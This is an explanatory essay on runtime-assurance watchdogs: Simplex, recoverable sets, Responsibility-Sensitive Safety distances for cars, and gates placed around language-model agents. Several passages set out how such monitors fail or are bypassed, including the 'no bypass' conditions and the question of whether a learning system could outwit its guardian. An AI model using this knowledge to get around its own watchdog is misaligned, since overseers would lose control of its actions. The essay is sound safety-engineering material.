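# Designing a conservative watchdog: keeping an AI system within acceptable bounds without having to outperform it

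## What a watchdog does and why it can be simpler than the system it watches

A watchdog is a component that checks the actions of another system and can block, change or replace them. The watched system is more capable than the watchdog but less trusted. It may act freely within its bounds, which are stated limits on outcomes or states. At each step, the watched system proposes an action and the watchdog checks it. Either the action goes through or a fallback takes over. The fallback is a simple, trusted behaviour that the designers prepared in advance. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance, because it checks for safety during operation rather than relying only on proof beforehand.

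The watched system can be a control program, a learned policy or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and its fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, so it needs almost none of the skill that a fighter pilot takes years to learn.

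A watchdog works with the recoverable set, the states from which some available action can still keep the system within the bounds from then on. This set is smaller than the set of all states within the bounds, because a system can be within them now and have no way to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The margin is the distance from the edge of the recoverable set at which the watchdog steps in. The watchdog can make two kinds of error: a missed danger, when it lets through an action that takes the system out of the recoverable set, and a needless intervention, when it steps in although the action was acceptable. Widening the margin generally reduces missed dangers but increases needless interventions. Some designs also use adaptive bounds, where the bounds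 or margins change during operation as evidence about the system or its surroundings comes in.

Engineers in many fields have reinvented the idea independently, so the same parts turn up under many names.

| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Watchdog | runtime assurance mechanism, safety filter, shield, verification gate |
| Watched system | primary, advanced, nominal or unverified controller; generator |
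| Bounds | constraint set, allowable set, contract |
| Recoverable set | viability kernel |
| Fallback | backup, recovery, reversionary or safety controller |

### Why checking can be simpler than choosing

The watched system has to choose the action that best serves its goal. Let $A$ be the set of actions available in state $s$, and let $V(s,a)$ measure how well action $a$ serves that goal. To find the $a$ in $A$ with the highest $V$, the system needs a usable estimate of $V$ and a way to search $A$. In driving, $V$ may depend on traffic, weather and what other people are about to do.

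Keeping within bounds means answering one yes-or-no question about one action and having one safe alternative. Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to, $b(s)$ for the fallback's action, and $R$ for the states from which the fallback can hold the system within the bounds indefinitely ($R$ is part of the recoverable set, sometimes all of it). The watchdog's rule is then

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in R, \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

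The goal $V$ does not appear in it. The guarantee follows by induction. If the system is in $R$, both an action that passes the check and a step of the fallback keep it in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ is therefore in $R$ after every step and never leaves the bounds. This argument assumes nothing about how the watched system picks its actions, so it still holds if designers retrain or replace that system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety gets no harder as the watched controller grows more complex. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a probabilistic version that holds even if the watched system is an adversary.

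A yes-or-no question can still be hard to answer. Checking whether a chess move throws away a drawn game, for example, can take the same study of the continuations as choosing a good move. In control engineering, the fallback often makes the question tractable. The watchdog can simulate its fallback from the state in question and test whether that one path stays within the bounds, instead of searching everything the system could do next for some way of staying safe. The F-16 system does this by forecasting its own recovery manoeuvre and acting on the forecast.

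The check can also be inexact, as long as it errs only on the side of caution. A watchdog that treats some recoverable states as lost will intervene needlessly, but this error will not make it miss a danger. Engineers call such a watchdog conservative. Designers can therefore replace an exact test that they cannot compute with a stricter one that they can. The test can be too strict, however. A watchdog that rejects every action is safe if its fallback is safe, but it makes the watched system useless.

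According to Hobbs and colleagues, a watchdog also adds cost and complexity, introduces more components that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and gives attackers a larger surface to target. They advise against adding one where a simple controller would do the job by itself, or where ordinary testing gives enough confidence in the complex controller. They regard a watchdog as extra assurance, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the watched system.

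### Sorting a list with a program nobody has proved

The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The critical property is correct order, and speed is only desirable. Suppose programmers can prove a bubble sort correct but not a more complicated program called ComplexFastSort. Bubble sort passes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbouring items and swapping them when they are out of order. It may need 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items, where a good fast sorter needs about 10,000.

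Sha's design gets the speed of the fast program without relying on it to be correct. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, which shields the bubble sort from the other program's faults. The fast sorter can access the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or modify any. When the fast sorter finishes, permute checks in one pass that the result is in order, which takes 999 comparisons for 1,000 items. A timer sets a deadline based on the fast sorter's expected speed. If the result arrives in time and passes the check, it becomes the output. Otherwise, the bubble sort sorts the list.

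Permute is essential because a test of order alone would pass a program that returned the number 1 a thousand times. Permute rules out any tampering with the items, so only their order is left to check, which takes little computation. The whole system therefore sorts correctly whatever fast sorter it uses, and Sha explicitly includes a human doing the sorting. In the worst case, it takes roughly the timer's setting plus the bubble sort's running time, and a faster sorter that had also been proved correct would shorten that.

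Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe an earlier version of the example with fewer parts, in which a quicksort's output goes through the proved bubble sort. If the list is already in order, the bubble sort can stop after one pass, which adds little time. Otherwise, it sorts the list correctly. The bubble sort is therefore both the check and the fallback. The later version separates these two jobs and also handles a fast sorter that loses items or never finishes.

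Sorting is unusually easy to check, because the list can wait while the check runs and the check fully establishes whether the answer is right. Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, and Sha notes that it may be impossible to determine whether one is correct, in the sense of meeting its specification. A slight left turn by an aircraft might be right or wrong depending on the traffic, the fuel and the destination. But a watchdog can often work out what state the turn would leave the aircraft in, and whether a simple controller could still stabilise it from there. The watchdog rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives every other command what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". This rule is the basis of Simplex, a design in which a simple, well-understood controller stands ready to take over from a complex one.

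Another of Sha's examples is a patient who, after major surgery, can press a button for more morphine from an infusion pump. Nobody can verify the patient, and no instrument can measure whether the pain justifies a particular press. But a pump that adds up recent doses can refuse one that would take the total too high, without assessing the pain. Because a watchdog gives commands the benefit of the doubt, it lets bad ones through as long as their results are recoverable. Even a flawless watchdog can let an aircraft fly safely to the wrong city.

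### Four conditions

The principle depends on four conditions: someone can state and check the bounds, a safe fallback exists, the watchdog observes enough in time, and the watched system cannot bypass it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that run on learned models, gives similar conditions: an independent checker works only if it has valid constraints, meets its timing requirements and fails sufficiently independently of the policy it checks. The survey also includes a feasible fallback among its requirements.

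The bounds for a speed limiter are easy to state because speed and the limit are both numbers. Nobody can build a similar device to prevent inconsiderate driving. People can usually recognise it, but they would disagree about some cases and could not write down a test for a machine to run on each turn of the wheel.

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example of a fallback that is not always safe. A car can safely stop on an empty street, but a sudden stop in traffic can endanger the cars around it. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* cites drivers' complaints about this danger and about frequent false alarms. Some machines cannot stop at all. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in a safe place.

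A smoke alarm in perfect working order gives no warning of carbon monoxide. The watchdog has to observe whatever distinguishes a safe state from a dangerous one, and early enough to act: *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that intervention is useful only while the system remains controllable, and cannot repair a hazard that is unobservable. Wan and colleagues put a number on the problem. Take two situations that call for different decisions, so that an action is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. Let $\delta$ bound how far the watchdog's information differs between them, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). Let $\bar\alpha$ be the worst-case risk of clearing a dangerous action, and $\beta$ the rate at which the watchdog may fail to clear the useful one. Then

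$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1.$$

If the dangerous and harmless actions produce identical readings ($\delta = 0$), a watchdog that clears the dangerous action at most 5 per cent of the time must refuse the harmless one at least 95 per cent of the time. A better sensor can reduce these refusals, but a better algorithm working from the same readings cannot.

A watchdog works only if the system it watches cannot get around it. Wan and colleagues state this requirement as a "no bypass" assumption with two parts. First, the watched system has no channel to the actuator, the part that carries out actions, except through the watchdog. Second, the set of actions the watchdog admits must not depend on anything the watched system supplies, beyond what is already in the watchdog's own record of observations and executed actions. People used to violate the first part when they replaced a blown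 fuse with a coin, which restored the power but removed the protection. An employee who fills in the risk assessment for his own project violates the second, even if every project goes through the approval office.

### From watchdog timers to runtime gates

Computers have long used a simple watchdog called a watchdog timer. It is a clock, in hardware or software, that the computer must restart at regular intervals. If a fault prevents this, the timer runs out and triggers a corrective action, typically putting the equipment into a safe state and rebooting. The timer contains no information about what the computer is for. It also catches very little, since a program that produces nonsense will go undetected if it restarts the timer on schedule.

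Checking a program's output, and not only whether the program is still running, goes back to a fault-tolerance method called the recovery block. Sha classes the sorting example under this method. Simplex, which dates from the mid-1990s, extended the approach to controllers, whose individual outputs may be impossible to judge. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller derived from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the new controller is flying the aircraft, it is supposed to stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

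Etzioni and Etzioni extended the idea to AI because they worried less about faults than about learning. They argued that learning systems drift from their programmers' guidelines and that no human can follow the drift in real time, so they proposed oversight systems called "AI Guardians". In their view, a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough not to be "outwitted or short-circuited". They compared it to a home circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects. The comparison supports the claim that a guardian can be simpler than the system it oversees, since a breaker can be simple because current is easy to measure. But household wiring does not learn, so the breaker is no evidence that a guardian could resist a system that might find a way round it. Their guardians are also a wider class than watchdogs,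 since they include auditors that examine decisions afterwards. The closest to a watchdog is the monitor in a self-driving car that watches for the car learning from human drivers to exceed the speed limit.

*Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) describes "conservative" but adaptive watchdog agents that keep an autonomous system's outputs within acceptable bounds. The agents don't have to be smarter than the system or work out the best decision, which Abbass and colleagues note would make the system unnecessary. The watchdog treats the system as a black box and has two jobs, of which only the first is simple. The first is to check an action against a list of hard and soft constraints. Breaking a soft constraint reduces comfort or efficiency, while breaking a hard one makes the action impermissible. This check takes time mostly proportional to the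 length of the list. The second job is to find, by testing, the inputs that would make the system misbehave. This can be NP-complete or worse, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

In the paper, Abbass and colleagues propose a design without experiments and acknowledge what could defeat it. What counts as right behaviour may change from one context to another. A long chain of harmless actions can also add up to harm, much as a thief can empty an account with payments that each stay under the card's limit. Keeping track of all the combinations could overwhelm the watchdog, and Abbass and colleagues see no easy general fix.

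In 2025 and 2026, developers were putting checks of this kind around language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or a command line. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent whose proposed tool calls pass through a verifier and an execution gateway. When data are missing or the evidence conflicts, a supervisor component halts all action, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a human. *AgentWall* (2026) intercepts each action before it reaches the user's machine and applies inspectable rules to allow it, deny it or ask the user for approval. *Agentao* (2026) has a permission engine with the same three outcomes.

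These gates copy the arrangement's basic sequence of proposal, check and refusal, but the check usually rests on less than it does in control engineering, where the designers know which states the fallback can handle. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that systems built on large general-purpose models typically have neither an explicit region of certified operation nor a verified fallback with formal conditions for switching to it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes Simplex as especially relevant to agents built on these models, but says that applying it to them is non-trivial and remains an open problem, because their failures come from probabilistic reasoning errors and protocol breaches rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

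*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces an agent's whole transcript to a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is inside a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has already gone through. The watchdog then has a finite number of states to consider, and one safety certificate can cover every agent, because a file system carries out a delete command the same way whichever agent issues it. This works only if the list and the description of the action together record everything that affects the outcome. If both omit the file's path, for example, the watchdog can't distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting the only backup.

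## Defining the bounds and the states that can still be saved

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken a rule against hitting walls. But if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it needs about 125 metres to stop. From two feet away, it can stop in time only if it is going slower than about 7 miles an hour. A watchdog that checked only for forbidden states would not intervene before the impact. Designers therefore have to identify both the bad states and the states that make a bad one unavoidable.

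Hobbs and colleagues define both in terms of the state $x$, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. They write each bound as a function $\varphi_i(x)$ that is zero or positive as long as the bound holds. The constraint set contains the states that satisfy every bound:

$$C = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

One of their examples is a pair of aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, which must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state has eight numbers, two for each aircraft's position and two for its velocity, and $\varphi$ is the distance between the aircraft minus 30. A wingman 31 metres from the leader is in the constraint set, but if it is closing fast it may have no time left to turn, climb or descend.

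A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows the controller never leaves it. The set is control invariant if some controller can make it forward invariant using the thrust, steering or braking the machine has. Many sets inside $C$ are control invariant, even the single state of a car parked short of the wall. The largest is the viability kernel, $K$, which is the recoverable set. The car two feet from the wall is in $C$ but outside $K$.

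Designers seldom have $K$, so they usually work with $R$, the set of states that their particular fallback can handle, where $R \subseteq K \subseteq C$. If a car's only fallback is to brake, its watchdog will treat some states as lost even though a swerve would save the car.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall, moving at speed $v$, and can brake at a constant rate $b$. Braking to a stop takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the car covers $v^2/2b$ metres. It can still stop if that distance is no more than $d$, which means

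$$v \leq \sqrt{2bd}.$$

With 50 metres left and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the highest recoverable speed is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 8 \cdot 50} = 28.3$ m/s, or about 102 km/h.

Brakes do not act at once, however. If the car travels at its original speed for $\tau$ seconds before it starts to slow down, the condition becomes $v\tau + v^2/2b \leq d$. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v \leq -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd}.$$

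A delay of half a second lowers the limit to 24.6 m/s, or about 88 km/h. A car at 27 m/s, which was recoverable under the first formula, can therefore no longer be saved, even with the same wall and brakes. The delay has to include the time the watchdog itself takes to sense and compute.

Hobbs and colleagues put the case without a delay into a general form. They place the wall at position zero, so that the car's position $x_1$ is negative as it approaches, and write $x_2$ for its velocity. They choose units in which the strongest braking equals 1. The recoverable set is then the set of states where $h(x) \geq 0$, with

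$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -2x_1 - x_2^2 & \text{if } x_2 > 0, \\ -x_1 & \text{if } x_2 \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

The first line is the stopping-distance condition, rearranged. For a braking rate of $b$, the 2 becomes $2b$. The second line covers a car standing still or backing away, which is recoverable as long as it has not hit the wall.

The function also shows which actions remain acceptable. Let $u$ be the car's acceleration, between $-1$ and 1. While the car is approaching, $h$ changes at the rate $-2x_2(1+u)$. Full braking ($u = -1$) keeps $h$ constant, and anything less reduces it. At the edge of the set, where $h = 0$, full braking is therefore the only acceptable action, and it brings the car to rest exactly at the wall. Further inside, the watched system may accelerate, coast or brake, as long as $h$ does not fall below zero. Nagumo's theorem extends this reasoning to other systems. Under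 some smoothness conditions, a set is forward invariant if the controller never lowers $h$ at points on the boundary.

A watchdog that acts at intervals has to test the state that an action leads to, as well as the present one. Suppose a car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 28 m/s, its brakes respond immediately, and the watchdog checks every tenth of a second. With $b = 8$, $h$ is $800 - 784 = 16$, so the car is recoverable. If it holds its speed until the next check, it will be 47.2 metres away and $h$ will be about $-29$. The watchdog has to refuse that action now, because at the next check no action would be good enough.

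### Computing the set beforehand or simulating the fallback

The formula for the car describes the recoverable set explicitly. Someone works it out before the system goes into operation, so the watchdog only has to evaluate one function at each check, which is fast. Engineers also have time to examine the set before anyone relies on it.

Finding the function is the hard part. School algebra is enough for the car, but most systems need more advanced methods. One is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises while a given controller is running, so a system that starts below some level stays below it. Another is to solve equations over a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 grid points, while the eight variables of the two aircraft give $10^{16}$. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for finding invariant sets generally do not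 scale to complex systems with many variables, and that the sets they do find can be much smaller than the largest possible one.

They show this loss even in a small example, a mass on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between $-1$ and 1. A Lyapunov function gives the ellipse $1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2 \leq 1$ as a safe set, which covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. The same controller would also keep the mass within bounds from some states outside the ellipse, but a watchdog that uses the ellipse has to treat them all as lost.

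The F-16 system uses the implicit approach, in which the watchdog simulates its fallback at each check and needs no formula for the whole set. The simulation covers only a limited time $T$, so the path must stay within the bounds and end in a backup set, a small set of states that the designers already know to be safe. For a car, the backup set can be the states in which it is at rest short of the wall. For a fixed-wing aircraft it can be a circle in clear air, and for a spacecraft a safe orbit. Since the system can remain in the backup set indefinitely, a simulation of a few seconds is enough to show that the fallback can keep it safe from then on.

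Extra variables slow each simulation but do not multiply the number of states the watchdog has to examine, because it follows only one path. The designers can also update the numbers in the simulation if the obstacle moves or the vehicle takes on a heavier load, whereas they might have to recompute an explicit set.

However, the watchdog has to run a new simulation at every check and finish it in time to act. The simulation also samples the path only at separate instants, so the real path could leave the bounds between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this approximation good enough for most practical purposes and suggest finer sampling or slightly tighter bounds where it is not.

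The accuracy of the forecast matters more. Suppose the simulation uses a braking rate of 8 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 6. From 50 metres away at 28 m/s, the forecast shows the car stopping after 49 metres. The real car needs 65 and hits the wall at nearly 14 m/s. An explicit set built with the same wrong number would fail in the same way, but with a simulated path, errors in the model or in the sensor readings can also grow with the path's length. Designers can leave a margin for uncertain braking or have the system estimate the braking limit as it drives, though both have drawbacks.

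Designers can combine the two approaches. The more states they can prove safe beforehand, the shorter the simulation has to be, because the fallback reaches one of those states sooner. Hobbs and colleagues describe the explicit approach as the special case in which the simulated path is a single point.

### Agreeing on what other drivers may do

Unlike a wall, other cars can brake or swerve. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car on a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and that avoiding this position entirely would amount to "staying in the parking lot". If other drivers might do anything at all, the recoverable set on a busy road is close to empty.

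Any useful bound therefore needs a limit on what others may do, and physics does not set one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, took theirs from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give and not something to take, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, though the car may still be in a crash that others cause.

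The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a following distance. The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at a rate $b_f$. It stops after $v_f^2/2b_f$ metres. Meanwhile the rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and it might be accelerating at a rate $a$ throughout. It reaches a speed of $w = v_r + a\rho$ and covers $\rho(v_r + w)/2$ metres, which is its average speed multiplied by the response time. Then it brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ until it stops. The gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two cars' distances:

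$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho(v_r + w)}{2} + \frac{w^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds before it responds. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55 metres, so the gap has to be about 40 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the gap can be about 22 metres. Engineers can measure how hard the rear car can brake, but how hard it should brake in ordinary traffic, with passengers on board and other cars behind it, is partly a choice.

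The formula also needs an assumption about how hard the front car can brake, since the rear car cannot check. Assuming harder braking covers more possible situations but keeps the cars further apart. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case of unlimited braking, where the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, this would increase the gap from 40 metres to 65. They argue that regulation should fix such values, because they determine what drivers are entitled to assume about one another.

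When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". It must start braking at $b_r$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction shows that this prevents the car from hitting the one in front. Each dangerous period starts at the edge of the safe distance, where the response still works, and ends either with a safe gap or at a standstill. A car can apply the rule to each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require a front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If they did, a car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

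Hasuo (2022) shows in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* how these parts fit the Simplex design. The safe-distance condition determines when to switch, the proper response is the fallback, and the complex driving software is the watched system.

### Proofs, criticism and standards

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance rule with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They proved that cars obeying the rule do not collide, whether one follows the other or they drive towards each other in the same lane. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that with any shorter gap, some behaviour that the assumptions permit ends in a crash. The same proof does not apply to sideways movement, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first, so they left that case to future work.

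Strauss and Mitsch also derived a monitor from the model and tested it in simulation on a rear car with faulty control software. The software kept accelerating for one time step after the car should have started its proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed. They designed this single scenario to hit the boundary, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how often such faults occur or how many a monitor would catch.

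The proof of minimality shows that the caution RSS is often criticized for comes from its assumptions, because the distance is already the smallest they allow. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations for self-driving cars, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version closer to the physical limits. RSS allows for the front car braking at full force just as the rear car is accelerating, which hardly ever happens. Anyone who wants shorter gaps has to argue for different assumptions.

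*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, and the front one brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear one at 8 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before. The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres while it responds and a little over a metre more before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of nearly 2 metres. The paper adds a term to cover this case. The later computer-checked proof does not contradict this finding, because that proof and the original both assume that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's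 maximum.

They worried more about how much the safe distance varies. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated distances from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. A rule that always assumed the worst case would be useless on a dry summer road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow ranges and proving a safe distance for each. Safety then depends on whether the car has identified the right range. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the research and employed one of its three authors, so these objections do not come from a rival.

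They also listed events that break the assumptions. The car in front might slide backwards down an icy hill, stop dead against a fallen boulder, or swerve to reveal a much slower car just ahead. In one case they cite, a lorry had spilled its load of slime eels across the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds a more ordinary failure, in which the car's sensors do not detect the vehicle in front, so RSS cannot guarantee that the car will not hit it.

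*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that leave some of the driving computation to computers outside the vehicle. The response time becomes critical in such a design because it has to include the time data takes to travel over the network. In the example with 4 m/s² of rear braking, adding half a second to the response time would raise the safe distance from about 40 metres to more than 56.

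IEEE (2021), the engineering standards body, reported that its working group had reviewed RSS alongside other formal models that contributors had submitted. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, was published in 2022 and is technology-neutral. For a range of traffic scenarios, it sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account, including how hard they might brake and how quickly they might respond. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

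In May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, IEEE 2846a, adding more scenarios and kinds of road user. The group had published IEEE 3321, a guide to applying the standard, in April 2025. The group's eight voting members in 2026 included Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. These companies have agreed on which assumptions a developer must consider, but the guide offers methods for finding values or ranges. This leaves much of the choice of numbers to developers, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make it.

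### Harms that nobody wrote down

The car-and-wall watchdog has only one bound, that the car must not reach the wall, so it would let the car run over a pedestrian standing in between. The designers could add a bound for pedestrians, but new bounds also change which states count as recoverable. Suppose the vehicle is a bus with standing passengers, who might fall if it brakes at more than 3 m/s². From 50 metres away, with no delay, the highest speed at which the bus can stop before the wall without exceeding that limit is 17.3 m/s, down from 28.3 m/s under full braking. A watchdog without the second bound, even one that calculated stopping distances correctly, would wait until only full braking could stop the bus in time, which could throw the passengers to the floor.

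RSS is open to the same problem because its formal safety guarantee covers only collisions. Hasuo notes that the proper response can be harsh by other standards, such as comfort. A car that keeps every distance RSS requires could still block an ambulance. RSS was designed to limit one such harm by excluding interpretations of the duty of care so cautious that the car would hold up traffic.

Some harms are also hard to translate into formulas, even when everyone accepts that they matter. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A merge that seems normal in one city may count as reckless in another. Hasuo treats it as a theorem that a car keeping the safe distance does not collide, but says there can be only an informal argument that a car following the rule behaves responsibly,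 because the responsibility principles are in ordinary language. A theorem prover can't check whether a formula for reckless cutting-in matches what people mean by "reckless".

The rules also have to cover every situation. Engineers write and prove RSS rules for one scenario at a time, such as following another car or crossing a junction, and the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo suggests using an incomplete list anyway, with the watchdog enforcing a rule where one applies and the driving software doing its best elsewhere. This is better than having no rules, but it leaves the driving software unsupervised in the situations that nobody analysed. Designers could instead make the watchdog refuse whatever no rule covers, but a car would then have to stop whenever it met something new, and stopping is not always safe.

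Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that provable bounds are possible only where people fully understand how the system behaves, and he gives RSS as the example. The ice and the eels suggest that even driving meets this condition only partly. For systems that people understand less well, he describes cruder limits such as the circuit breakers of financial markets, which cap price movements without relying on a model of the market. They can stop a crash in progress but give much weaker assurance, and Manheim notes that traders' algorithms still manipulate prices within the limits.

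He proposes a middle course in which people review the limits as conditions change, without having to approve each action. Someone other than the system's operator, such as an industry body or a regulator, could set the limits. One of his examples is software that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might feed it misleading messages until it learned to ban the attacker's opponents. One possible bound would forbid the software to suspend certain types of account without human review. A watchdog could easily enforce this bound, but the bound would protect only the types that someone had thought to list.

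## Choosing a fallback that is safe when it is needed

When a watchdog refuses an action, the machine still has to do something. An aircraft keeps flying between commands, and a car that stops may be on a level crossing. If the fallback is dangerous when it takes over, a correct refusal can do more harm than the refused action would have.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts. Its engineers call the watched system the high-performance controller, the fallback the high-assurance controller, and the watchdog the decision logic.

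Many times a second, sensors measure the state of the plant (the machine under control), and each controller computes a command. The decision logic passes on the high-performance controller's command only if the high-assurance controller could still recover the plant at the next check. Otherwise it sends the high-assurance controller's command, and it can return control to the high-performance controller once the plant is safe again.

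According to Sha, designers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The decision logic also needs to be verified. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking, an automated search through a design's possible states, to help create and verify this logic in an industrial case study, then generated verified hardware code from the result.

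### Finding the states the fallback can recover

The decision logic needs a way to test whether a state is in $R$, the set of states the fallback can handle. Designers often build this test from a Lyapunov function $V$, which decreases as the fallback returns the system to its target state.

The mass on a damped spring shows how to prove that $V$ falls. The fallback gives the mass an acceleration of $-x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is its position and $x_2$ its velocity. The safe ellipse of Hobbs and colleagues comes from the function

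$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

To find how $V$ changes over time, differentiate it and replace the rates of change of position and velocity with $x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$:

$$\dot V = (2.4x_1 + 0.2x_2)\,x_2 + (0.2x_1 + 2.2x_2)(-x_1 - x_2) = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2.$$

The result is negative unless the mass is at rest in the centre, so $V$ can only fall. A mass that starts in the ellipse $V \leq 1$ therefore stays in it while the fallback is in control.

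The decision logic only has to calculate one number, $V$. At position 0.6 and velocity 0.5, $V$ is 0.77, so the fallback can recover the mass. At position 0.8 and velocity 0.6, $V$ is 1.26, so the decision logic treats the state as unrecoverable, even though the fallback would stop the mass at about 0.94, just inside the bound of 1. Other functions can also define the region. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which they describe as Lyapunov-like proofs of safety.

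In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind around a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. The watched system is a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback multiplies the errors in the angles and speeds of the arm and rod by fixed numbers and adds the results to set the motor's voltage.

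They looked for the largest ellipsoid that would fit inside the region from which the fallback returns the rod to balance. An "instability index" gives the pendulum's position within the ellipsoid, from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge. The monitor runs every two milliseconds, and calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. The fallback takes over if the index reaches 1 or if the network fails to deliver a command on time. The second condition matters because the network's command took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, and the control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds.

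In one run, after a strong push, the network's commands moved the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the rod back close to balance, and then the network resumed control. The mechanism worked on real hardware in this case, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

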